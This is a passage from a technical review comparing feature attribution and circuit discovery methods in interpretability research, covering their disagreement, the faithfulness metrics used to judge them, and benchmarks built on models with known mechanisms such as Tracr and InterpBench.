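For ten of the fifteen pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative on more than one defendant. But a rank correlation over seven features is a rough measure. Its standard deviation for two random rankings is 0.41, so two methods that agree moderately on average can easily have a negative correlation on some defendants.

Agreement was lower on the news items, which averaged about 44 words. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words and found a rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which they describe as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. Chance would give only about 0.02, however, so even these low values can be several times chance. The gradient and gradient times input, which had disagreed strongly on the tables, had a feature agreement of 0.61 against a chance level of 0.25, or 0.48 after correcting for chance. LIME's rank correlations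 with the other methods were 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were 0.2 to 0.4.

On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Both scored whole regions of the image. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement depends on how finely the image is divided. Their results don't establish this, because they tested no pair of methods at both levels, and integrated gradients had also disagreed with SmoothGrad on tabular data. The feature agreement of 0.95 is also hard to judge without the number of regions per image, which determines how much agreement to expect by chance.

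*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods with a reporting checklist, describes the median rank correlations in Krishna and colleagues' study as below 0.5. That description fits the results for news items better than those for image regions. The paper also argues that disagreement is informative only between methods that share a baseline, a path, a way of perturbing the input, and a rule for what the model outputs when some features are missing. Krishna and colleagues kept the model, the inputs and k the same across methods, but not these four choices.

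They report that Neely and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that LIME, integrated gradients, attention weights and several other explanation methods disagree when compared using Kendall's τ. This is the share of feature pairs that two methods rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

Comparable figures for token attribution on current language models are hard to find. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) studies a related problem, scoring the documents in a language model's training data by their influence on an output. Besides rank correlations, the paper proposes a test in which a classifier receives one method's scores for two documents and predicts which of them another method ranks higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. The same test would work for the words of a prompt.

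### What people do when methods conflict

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies each looked at five pairs of explanations for the defendants' model. For each pair of methods, Krishna and colleagues had picked the defendant for whom the two methods' rankings correlated best. Even so, participants said in 68% of their answers that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

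Participants who saw a disagreement then had to say which explanation they would rely on, and in 38% of cases they answered that it depends. They chose KernelSHAP most often, in 66.7% of the disagreements, and gradient times input least often, in 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, with newer methods preferred. In another 32%, participants said that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky because an explanation that matches what the user already believed will seldom reveal that the model relies on something unexpected.

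Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses about everyday work gave either an arbitrary rule for resolving disagreements or no way to resolve them. This figure comes from only 14 people, of whom seven had favourite methods or rules of thumb, five had no answer, and two would measure how accurately each explanation reflects the model.

### Estimated and measured patching scores

For circuits, the nearest equivalent is Syed and colleagues' comparison of EAP's estimates with true patching scores, which gave an R² of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they take to mean that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

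The slope of 0.531 is low because the correlation is weak, not because the two sets of scores differ much in spread. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the ratio of the spreads is 0.531/0.52, or about 1.02. Edges with unusually large EAP scores will still tend to be overestimates, as Syed and colleagues found when they examined the outliers.

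### Gradient methods and ACDC on judging tasks

Feldhus and colleagues made the fullest comparison of circuits, studying language models that grade text. They used five datasets, including restaurant reviews, grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each dataset had two versions, one with ratings from 1 to 5 and one with labels such as yes or no, for a total of ten tasks.

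They compared two variants of edge attribution patching, PEAP and LRPEAP. PEAP scores each token position separately. LRPEAP, which they developed, is identical except that it replaces the ordinary gradient with one computed by layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing credit backwards through a network. Both methods used the same prompt pairs and output measure, and each circuit consisted of the top 200 edges.

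The Jaccard index, averaged over the ten tasks and two models (Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B), was 0.42 for edges and 0.54 for components. An index of 0.42 means that two circuits of equal size share about 59% of their edges. Random edge sets exceeded 0.058 at most 1% of the time. Results for single tasks varied less on Qwen (0.37 to 0.50) than on Gemma (0.20 to 0.60).

Whether 0.42 is high depends partly on how consistent a single method's results are across samples. For Qwen on MNLI, PEAP circuits from two halves of the data overlapped by 65–70%, while PEAP and LRPEAP circuits overlapped by 37%, so the choice of method mattered more than the choice of prompts. For Gemma rating restaurant reviews, the two methods overlapped by 50%, slightly more than the earlier ceiling of 46.5% for the top 100 edges. The overlap can exceed that ceiling because both methods used the same prompts, so their results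 share any peculiarities of the sample. Agreement between halves is a ceiling only for methods that use separate samples.

The remaining disagreement was large enough to change a conclusion. Feldhus and colleagues measured how much the circuits for different judging tasks overlap. On Gemma, the edge overlap between tasks was 16–42% with PEAP and 52–57% with LRPEAP. A researcher using only PEAP might therefore conclude that most edges are specific to one task, while one using only LRPEAP might conclude that most are shared by several. The methods differed less on component overlap. Their results were within three percentage points of each other for two of the three task pairs they list, but for the third, PEAP gave 48.8% and LRPEAP 65.6%. Both methods also identified the same three late attention heads as shared by the rating and yes/no versions of the grammar task.

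ACDC was too slow for the full comparison, so Feldhus and colleagues ran all three methods on ten prompt pairs from MNLI, again keeping 200 edges each.

| Pair of methods | Edges, Qwen | Edges, Gemma | Components, Qwen | Components, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAP and LRPEAP | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| PEAP and ACDC | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| LRPEAP and ACDC | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

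Feldhus and colleagues report that ACDC's edge overlap with the gradient methods is 6.6 to 24.5 times the level for random circuits. The random level is again the 99th percentile, here about 0.0025, which is the Jaccard index of two 200-edge circuits that share one edge (1/399). A multiple of 11 therefore means about 11 shared edges out of 200. By the same calculation, PEAP and LRPEAP share about 95 edges on Qwen.

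The random level also varies widely. In the full comparison it was 0.031 for Qwen, about twelve times higher, presumably because the random circuits were drawn from a smaller pool of edges. Measured against that level, ACDC's 0.03 would be no better than chance.

Using only ten prompt pairs lowers agreement even between the gradient methods, PEAP and LRPEAP. On Gemma, their edge overlap for MNLI was above 0.5 with the full data and 0.21 with ten pairs. The small sample must also explain some of ACDC's disagreement with them, but it cannot explain all of it, because on identical prompts PEAP and LRPEAP still agreed with each other several times better than either did with ACDC.

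### Equal-sized circuits in five small models

ACDC agreed much more closely with the gradient methods in the study by Bayat Makou and colleagues. They used 75 ACDC circuits for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each circuit, they ranked the model's edges by EAP-IG score and kept the top-ranked ones, as many as ACDC had kept. They then did the same with EAP.

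They give no chance level, but it can be calculated from the size of the circuits. The densities in this table come from the data they used to choose ACDC's threshold, and vary slightly across the other conditions.

| Model | Share of edges kept | ACDC and EAP | ACDC and EAP-IG | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 32.9% | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 160M | 12.2% | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 410M | 4.3% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
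| 1B | 9.4% | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 1.4B | 2.6% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

All ten overlap figures are well above chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that overlap falls as models get larger. Overlap follows circuit density even more closely, since ranking the five models by density, but not by size, exactly reproduces the order of both overlap columns. Chance accounts for part of the trend. With it removed, the EAP-IG figures fall from 0.50 to 0.27 instead of from 0.60 to 0.28. The amount of data also varied, because memory limits reduced the number of prompts ACDC used from 256 on the two smallest models to 64 on the largest. Five models are too few to separate these influences.

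In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits with as many edges as ACDC's reached only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's reached 79–99%. The overlaps therefore mostly compare a working circuit with an incomplete one. EAP-IG picks the edges with the highest scores, which do not necessarily connect into a working circuit, and it needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to reach even half of the full model's accuracy.

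### Overlap with the hand-found heads

Seth and colleagues at Lexsi Labs ran six methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small using CircuitKIT, a software library the company publishes. For each method, they counted how many of the 15 highest-scoring components were among 15 attention heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. They did not compare the methods with one another.

Three of the methods belong to the EAP family. One of these, EAP-GP, resembles EAP-IG but follows a path adapted to the model rather than a straight line between the two prompts. IBCircuit learns a mask over the components. CD-T splits every internal value into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks both through the network.

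| Method | Hand-found heads in its top 15 | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-GP | 10 | 0.50 |
| EAP | 9 | 0.43 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 0.43 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.20 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.07 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.00 |
| Random choice (calculated) | 1.4 on average | about 0.05 |

A random choice from the model's 144 heads and 12 MLPs would find two or more of the reference heads about 44% of the time, so ACDC's result is indistinguishable from chance. This is probably because Seth and colleagues had to convert ACDC's variable-sized set of edges into a ranking of components with a fixed number to keep. They attribute ACDC's poor scores to this conversion rather than to the search itself. ACDC's top 15 also included all twelve heads of one layer, which looks more like an artefact than a finding.

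Earlier evidence supports that reading. Syed and colleagues compared EAP and ACDC with circuits found by hand across the full range of circuit sizes, so the choice of a single size could not favour either method. EAP did better on two of the three tasks, but ACDC with the KL divergence did better on the third.

The rule for setting circuit size seems to determine which method appears to fail. When Seth and colleagues fixed the number of components, ACDC's circuit recovered 21% of the model's behaviour in their patching test, while EAP-IG's recovered all of it. When Bayat Makou and colleagues set the number of edges to match ACDC's, EAP-IG failed instead.

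CD-T's zero also needs careful reading, because 12 of its top 15 components were MLPs and the reference list contains only attention heads, so it could have matched three at most. The data also differed slightly between methods, since CD-T and IBCircuit use only clean prompts while the other four also need corrupted ones. Seth and colleagues used a single random seed and say they do not intend the comparison as a general ranking.

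Two methods can score similarly against a reference without agreeing closely with each other. EAP found nine of the fifteen heads and EAP-GP found ten, but they could have as few as four of those heads in common.

### Families of methods, and coarse and fine detail

Of these comparisons, only the one on ten prompt pairs changes the family of method while keeping the prompts and the number of edges the same. On Qwen, PEAP and LRPEAP shared roughly 95 edges with each other, but each shared only 11 to 13 with ACDC. This comparison covers one dataset, however, and the gap was narrower on Pythia, where an ACDC circuit and an EAP or EAP-IG circuit of the same size shared between 40% and 75% of their edges. The two studies differ in task, model, density and number of prompts, so comparing them does not show which of these matters most.

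High agreement within a family also comes partly from shared design. PEAP and LRPEAP differ only in how they compute the backward pass, so their overlap of 0.42 shows how much that one choice can change a circuit, not how well two independent methods agree.

The usual division of attribution methods into gradient and perturbation methods predicts agreement poorly. On the tables, the plain gradient and integrated gradients disagreed strongly, although both are gradient methods. Whether a method multiplies by the feature's value predicted agreement better there. On the news items, however, the gradient methods agreed more with one another than with LIME or KernelSHAP.

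At the component level, much of the extra agreement is again due to chance. On Qwen, ACDC's overlap with the gradient methods rises from 0.03 for edges to about 0.15 for components, but the 99th percentile for random circuits at the component level is about 0.10. On Gemma, the component overlap of about 0.3 is clearly above the random level. Feldhus and colleagues also compared PEAP and LRPEAP by layer. For Gemma on MNLI, both methods concentrate their edges in roughly layers 20 to 47. This agreement is real but not very specific, because those layers make up more than half of the model.

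The model also affects how well methods agree. Methods agreed almost unanimously on He and colleagues' shortest-path network, probably largely because its training penalised large weights until little remained besides the ten-parameter circuit. Krishna and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect on tabular data, where attribution methods disagreed at least as much about the neural network as about the logistic regression.

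## The view that methods should be judged by what their circuits do, not by whether they match

Many circuit researchers think methods should be judged by the faithfulness of their circuits, meaning how closely the circuits behave like the full model, rather than by how much the circuits overlap. Researchers study a circuit in place of the full model, so if the two behave differently, what they learn from the circuit may be false of the model, even if another method found a similar circuit. Low overlap would not trouble these researchers, because in their view a mismatch with another method's circuit is no reason to reject a faithful one.

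Hanna and colleagues argued in the paper that introduced EAP-IG that methods should be judged by what their circuits do. They add that scoring a method by overlap requires a reference circuit, usually one found by hand, which may be unreliable. Measuring faithfulness requires only the model. Bhaskar and colleagues agree, because hand-found circuits come from testing one ablation at a time, so a better method might find different ones.

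### How well overlap predicts faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues built circuits in GPT-2 small from edge scores computed with EAP, EAP-IG and activation patching. They used six tasks, including IOI, completing a year, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming a capital's country. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the model's performance on corrupted prompts and 1 is its performance on clean ones.

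For IOI, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-found circuit's components had a faithfulness of 0%. For the year-completion task, the equivalent circuit reached 51%. These results count against judging circuits by component overlap in particular, since a circuit can include the right heads and still lack the connections between them.

The verb task shows that edge overlap can also mislead. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the activation patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, but EAP's circuit performed poorly and the other two performed well. Hanna and colleagues think EAP missed one crucial edge, from the input to the first MLP. Missing one edge barely changes the Jaccard index, which is 0.99 for two 250-edge circuits that differ in a single edge.

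Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks, after adding three more tasks that they expected to resemble the first six. Overlap predicted faithfulness across tasks fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86 for components and 0.83 for edges. They attribute much of this to the easy cases, because circuits with almost nothing in common will obviously fail on each other's tasks. Overlap was less informative in the middle of its range. For example, the circuits for naming a country and for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") had a component overlap of 0.58, but the category circuit scored 0.61 on the country task, while the country circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task.

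No symmetric index can predict both numbers, so Hanna and colleagues also tried containment. It captured the advantage of the category circuit, which was much larger than the other circuits, but overestimated the similarity of other pairs. They conclude that moderate overlap predicts little, but they tested few task pairs, so this is better supported as a warning than as a general law.

### Scoring a method at every circuit size

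Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, turned this view into a public benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track covers four tasks and four language models, plus one model with a known mechanism. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. Hanna and colleagues measured a logit difference of 3.80 for GPT-2 small on clean IOI prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones. With those values, a circuit that reaches 3.00 has a faithfulness of 2.97/3.77, or 0.79.

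Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out the heads working against the right answer can favour "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. Whether this is good depends on the purpose. Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two scores because they observed that researchers had used it both to find the parts that help performance and to find every part that matters.

Both scores summarise faithfulness over ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single cut-off. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. Here are invented curves for two methods, with three sizes instead of ten.

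| Share of edges kept | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The trapezoidal rule multiplies the width of each interval by the average of its two end values. For method A,

CPR = 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.125.

Its distances from 1 are 0, 0.5 and 0, so

CMD = 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.225.

For method B, the same steps give a CPR of 0.775 and a CMD of 0.125. Method A has a better CPR because its middle circuit outperforms the model, but method B's circuits stay closer to the model's behavior, including where the model performs badly, so its CMD is better.

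Real methods also rank differently on CMD and CPR. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), published after a contest built on the benchmark, reports results for multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B. A method that scores whole components with integrated gradients had a CMD of 0.33, much worse than EAP's 0.09 (lower is better), but it had the highest CPR, 1.87 against EAP's 1.00.

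A method's two scores may not describe the same circuits, either. If they did, CMD could not be smaller than the gap between CPR and 1, yet for IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. The two scores must come from different selections of edges, presumably those with the most positive scores for CPR and those with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

Both areas also give little weight to small circuits, which researchers usually want to study. Half of the horizontal axis covers circuits with more than 50% of the edges, and only 2% of it covers circuits with less than 2%. If a method's circuits failed completely at every size up to 2% of the edges and matched the model perfectly from 5% upwards, its CMD would be about 0.03, the same as EAP and EAP-IG score for IOI in GPT-2 small. A low CMD therefore does not guarantee that a method finds small faithful circuits.

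### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

The main objection to this view is that measures of faithfulness disagree with one another, much as the methods do. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices behind any such measurement. Researchers decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths, what replacement value to use, and which token positions to ablate. They also decide whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Each of the seven earlier studies the paper reviews made a different combination of these choices.

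Miller and colleagues then retested the hand-found IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. The median recovery rose well above 100% when they ablated edges instead of whole components and kept to the token positions that the circuit specifies, a setup they consider the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had proposed. Ablating at every token position lowered the score, and so did ablating with values from another prompt instead of average values. Some combinations gave scores below 0%.

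The result depends even on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio of the circuit's average to the model's. Miller and colleagues took the ratio for each prompt and then averaged, which gave much higher figures. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5. The ratio of the averages is 85%, but the average of the ratios, 75% and 500%, is 288%. On real prompts, some outlying ratios were in the tens of thousands of percent.

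An ablation can also add information. One circuit recalls which of three sports a famous player plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced the values in the rest of the model with those from a prompt about a player of a different sport, the new values pushed the circuit towards the wrong sport. It got 0% of the answers right, although guessing would get 33%.

Miller and colleagues' clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, and the circuit can leave the edge out. Setting the value to zero destroys the positions, so the edge has to stay under that ablation. Three discovery algorithms had seemed to fail on this model because their designers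 used prompt replacement, while an earlier study had defined the correct circuit by setting values to zero. All three were perfect when judged against the circuit defined by prompt replacement. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts defines a best circuit only in combination with a specific ablation and output measure.

These results show that scores change, but a method could keep its rank if all scores changed by the same amount. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested rankings directly. They made many equal-sized variants of known circuits and scored each by KL divergence from the full model. On separate prompts, they measured how often each variant gave the model's answer or, in the year-completion task, a valid answer. For that task, the two measures ranked 4.4% of pairs of variants in opposite orders when the KL score used values from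 other prompts, and 53.4%, about what chance would produce, when it used zeros.

Among circuits that discovery methods had found in four language-model tasks, 18.0% of pairs were reversed with values from other prompts, 27.6% with averages and 41.2% with zeros. Geng and colleagues describe these reversals as cases where faithfulness favors the worse circuit. But they decide which circuit is worse with another faithfulness test, which always uses values from other prompts and so puts averages and zeros at a disadvantage. When both measures used values from other prompts, the circuit with the better KL score typically lost only one or two percentage points in matching answers. With 100 test prompts, sampling noise could explain many of those cases, but it cannot explain the reversals with zeros on the year task, where the average loss was over 25 points.

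Using several output measures helps only partly. In 8.5% of the comparisons between discovered circuits, the circuit that matched fewer answers scored better on all three measures: KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference.

### Metrics for attribution scores conflict too

The same problem has a longer record in feature attribution. Chan, Kong and Liang, in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, found that widely used metrics conflicted on which explanations were better. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, found the same for classifiers of tabular data and concluded that users have no clear way to pick the most faithful explanation. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues had shown that the method one metric ranks highest is often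 ranked lowest by another.

The largest test, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), applied 20 metrics to 17 attribution methods on images and three-dimensional data, for 7,560 combinations of method, metric, model and dataset. It checked whether metrics meant to assess the same property ranked a method more consistently than random ranking would. For KernelSHAP and two other methods, the metrics usually agreed more than chance. For gradient times input, occlusion (covering parts of the image) and two more, they did so in only about 27% of cases on images, where chance alone would produce about 10% at the significance level used. The test may also miss real agreement when it compares few metrics, so the metrics were not necessarily random in the remaining cases. Klein and colleagues recommend ranking methods on many metrics and reporting the spread of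 the ranks along with their average.

Conflicts can arise even when every metric works as intended. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three standard criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the criteria are easy to illustrate. Sufficiency asks how much of the model's confidence survives when only the selected words remain, and comprehensiveness asks how much is lost when those words are deleted. Take the review "decent, not bad", and suppose that a model gives these probabilities of a positive verdict:

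| Words the model receives | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| decent, not bad | 0.90 |
| decent | 0.70 |
| not | 0.40 |
| not bad | 0.75 |
| decent, bad | 0.30 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness favor different one-word explanations here, and neither criterion is wrong. Keeping only "decent" lowers confidence by just 0.20, compared with 0.50 for "not", so "decent" does better on sufficiency. But deleting "not" lowers confidence by 0.60, compared with 0.15 for "decent", so "not" does better on comprehensiveness.

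### The case for a fixed protocol

Defenders of functional tests can accept all this and still want a benchmark. Mueller and colleagues concede that "No choice of m is perfect" and that the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task. Their benchmark settles these choices for everyone, which in metrological terms specifies a measurand. It pairs each prompt with a fixed corrupted prompt and scores every method with the same formula at the same circuit sizes, so researchers can't choose the ablation that favors their own method. They also can't tune a circuit to the test prompts, because they upload their circuits for scoring on a private test set, which for IOI contains names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data.

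Using the same ablation for every circuit makes scores comparable, but the choice of ablation can change which circuit scores better. The benchmark evaluates circuits with values from corrupted prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP scored better when it also used such values to find the circuit (a CMD of 0.03) than when it used averages (0.29). Mueller and colleagues expected this gap because the first setting resembles the evaluation more closely. The benchmark's results are therefore good evidence about which method to use for that kind of intervention, but weak evidence about which would do best under another.

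Some conventions are also better justified than others. Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring explanations to be faithful leaves several choices open, and that the explanation's use should settle them. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must by law give the main reasons. The notice's form and purpose support some choices of metric and leave others undecided. Miller and colleagues make a similar suggestion for circuits. A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next can ablate with zeros, while one who wants only the mechanism for choosing between the names can ablate with averages.

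### Equal scores, different circuits

Even under a fixed protocol, different circuits can score equally well. Bhaskar and colleagues ran edge pruning with 12 random seeds on each of three tasks and got nearly identical faithfulness every time. The circuits mostly had pairwise Jaccard indices of 0.5 to 0.7, meaning that two circuits shared roughly 67% to 82% of their edges. Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits are a more extreme case, since both perform perfectly but have only 4.1% of edges in common. Somebody who wants to know which heads to monitor, or what will happen if one is removed, would get different answers from the two circuits and could not use their scores to choose between them.

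Hanna and colleagues partly anticipate this. They write that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, but that one that is also complete, with no important component missing, should be "relatively unique". They suspect that one of their most faithful circuits, for the category task, may have scored well by leaving out heads that work against the right answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues check for missing parts by keeping only the edges outside the circuit and seeing whether performance falls to nearly zero. A more thorough test would compare the circuit with the model under many random ablations, but Hanna and colleagues think this would take a lot of computation and do not know how to choose the ablations sensibly. They accept that overlap with a hand-found circuit could measure completeness if the hand-found circuit is itself complete.

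## The view that disagreement is error, to be checked on models with a known mechanism

Researchers who regard disagreement as error argue that if two methods return different circuits for the same model, at least one has made a mistake. To find out which, they want a better reference than a hand-found circuit, because nobody knows whether such a circuit is complete. The one for IOI probably isn't. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, patched the components of GPT-2 small one at a time on 10,000 IOI prompts, and some components outside the hand-found circuit affected the answer more than some inside it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, compare current practice to inventing a microscope lens without ever being able to point it at a familiar shape. Researchers can instead build a model whose mechanism they know in advance, run both methods on it and count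 the errors.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Tracr turns an operation on individual tokens into an MLP, and an operation that selects some positions and averages a value over them into an attention head.

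To compute the proportion of characters so far that are "x", the program marks each character with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to each position. For "xacx" the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr represents the program as a graph, works out which values each step can take, converts each step into a ready-made MLP or attention block, assigns the blocks to layers, and writes out the weights. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. The finished model has four layers, but only the middle two do anything, so a method that includes the last MLP in the circuit has made an error.

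Compiled models look quite different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share a dimension, whereas trained networks seem to pack many variables into overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed model that sorts numbers was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (identical directions would give 1). It had apparently begun to store each number's target position in a different format, so the researchers could no longer be certain of its mechanism. They advise treating a test on compiled models as "a minimum bar".

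### Training a network to follow a chosen algorithm

The models in InterpBench, from Gupta and colleagues, are instead trained to have a known mechanism. The benchmark contains 86 small transformers, of which 85 implement RASP programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. Before training, the researchers decide which component will hold each variable of the algorithm. During training, they use interchange interventions, which apply activation patching to the algorithm and the network at the same time.

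In the IOI model, for example, one variable is the position of the repeated name. When a prompt repeats John, the algorithm answers "Mary", but replacing this variable with its value from a second prompt that repeats Mary changes the answer to "John". Training penalises the network unless it also answers "John" when the matching component is given its value from the second prompt.

This alone does not stop other components from helping with the task, and Gupta and colleagues found that these components did help. Their stricter version therefore also patches components that have no assigned role and penalises any resulting change from the correct answer. A third penalty keeps the unpatched network accurate. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until they passed both kinds of intervention test on every validation example.

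Gupta and colleagues then ran five discovery methods on these 16 models. Two were forms of subnetwork probing, which learns masks through training, as edge pruning does. One masks whole components and the other masks edges. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for edges, which is the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. The effect size in the table is the probability that the first method's AUROC on a random model is higher than the second method's on another random model.

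| Comparison | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC against EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| EAP-IG against EAP | 0.89 | 0.0006 |
| ACDC against component probing | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| ACDC against EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| ACDC against edge probing | 0.54 | 0.03 |

In the last row, a tiny effect is significant with only 16 models, which looks odd. Gupta and colleagues say they used the Mann–Whitney test, which would give a p-value of about 0.7 here. The published values instead fit the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods model by model, so ACDC's advantage over edge probing was probably small but consistent. The data don't establish Gupta and colleagues' other conclusion, that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, because a comparison on 16 models could easily miss a modest difference.

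EAP did badly, but this may be due to the way Gupta and colleagues made the models. EAP relies on the gradient at a single point, and the trained models had very small gradients, possibly because training had continued until they passed every intervention test.

Known mechanisms can also expose errors in faithfulness scores. Geng and colleagues compared the built-in circuits of ten InterpBench models with altered versions of equal size. On a model that swaps neighbouring elements of a list, the KL score with zero ablation rated the altered circuit above the built-in one in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, the altered circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average than the built-in one. Without a built-in circuit, it would be harder to tell whether the KL score or the answer-matching test was wrong.

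### How well anyone knows the built-in circuit

Replacing the activations of components outside the InterpBench circuits with values from other prompts, as was done in training, has almost no effect on the models' outputs, but setting them to zero has large effects for some components. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of the outputs. Gupta and colleagues concede that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

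Switching off everything outside the circuit at once is a harder test. When those components were set to their average values, 2 of the 14 classification models still got every answer right, but the accuracy of a model that only copies its input fell to 63%. Part of the drop may come from pushing the network into a state that doesn't occur in normal use. Backup components may also contribute, because training patched only one unassigned component at a time. For the 69 models added later, Gupta and colleagues patched a random half of the unassigned components together to make backups less likely.

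### Images whose informative pixels are known

For feature attribution, researchers more often build the data than the model. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype platform from PTB, the German metrology institute that took part in the X-ray comparison. Users upload the code of an attribution method, and the platform runs it on trained classifiers, using images whose informative pixels the designers know. In the images from *XAI-TRIS* (2023), the classifier has to tell T-shaped from L-shaped Tetris pieces on noisy backgrounds, and only the pixels of the pieces are informative. Another dataset adds artificial lesions to brain scans of healthy adults, and the classifier has to tell round lesions from irregular ones.

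One of the platform's three scores is the share of an explanation's total importance that falls on informative pixels, so an explanation that places 30 of its 40 units there scores 0.75. Clark and colleagues report that popular methods often struggle to beat random baselines on such benchmarks.

Many of the errors involve suppressor variables. A suppressor has no statistical association with the target but helps a model remove noise from a feature that does. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to correct for age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the normal value is 100 plus half a person's age, and that the risk depends only on the excess over it:

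excess = blood pressure − 100 − 0.5 × age.

A 60-year-old with a blood pressure of 145 has an excess of 15. The baseline is a 40-year-old with a blood pressure of 120, whose excess is 0. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values computed against this baseline all give +25 to blood pressure and −10 to age. By Haufe and colleagues' standard, all three methods are wrong about age, but comparing them with one another would not reveal the error because their results are identical.

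That standard allows a feature to receive importance only if it is statistically associated with the target. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and plain gradients among the methods that violate it. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, had already found that most of the methods they tested could not tell suppressors from important features, even on linear data. Deletion tests of faithfulness don't catch the error, because removing age does make the model worse. A method called Pattern avoids the error in linear models by relating the model's output to each feature separately. In the example, the output is unrelated to age, so age gets a score of zero. The group has since extended the idea to non-linear models.

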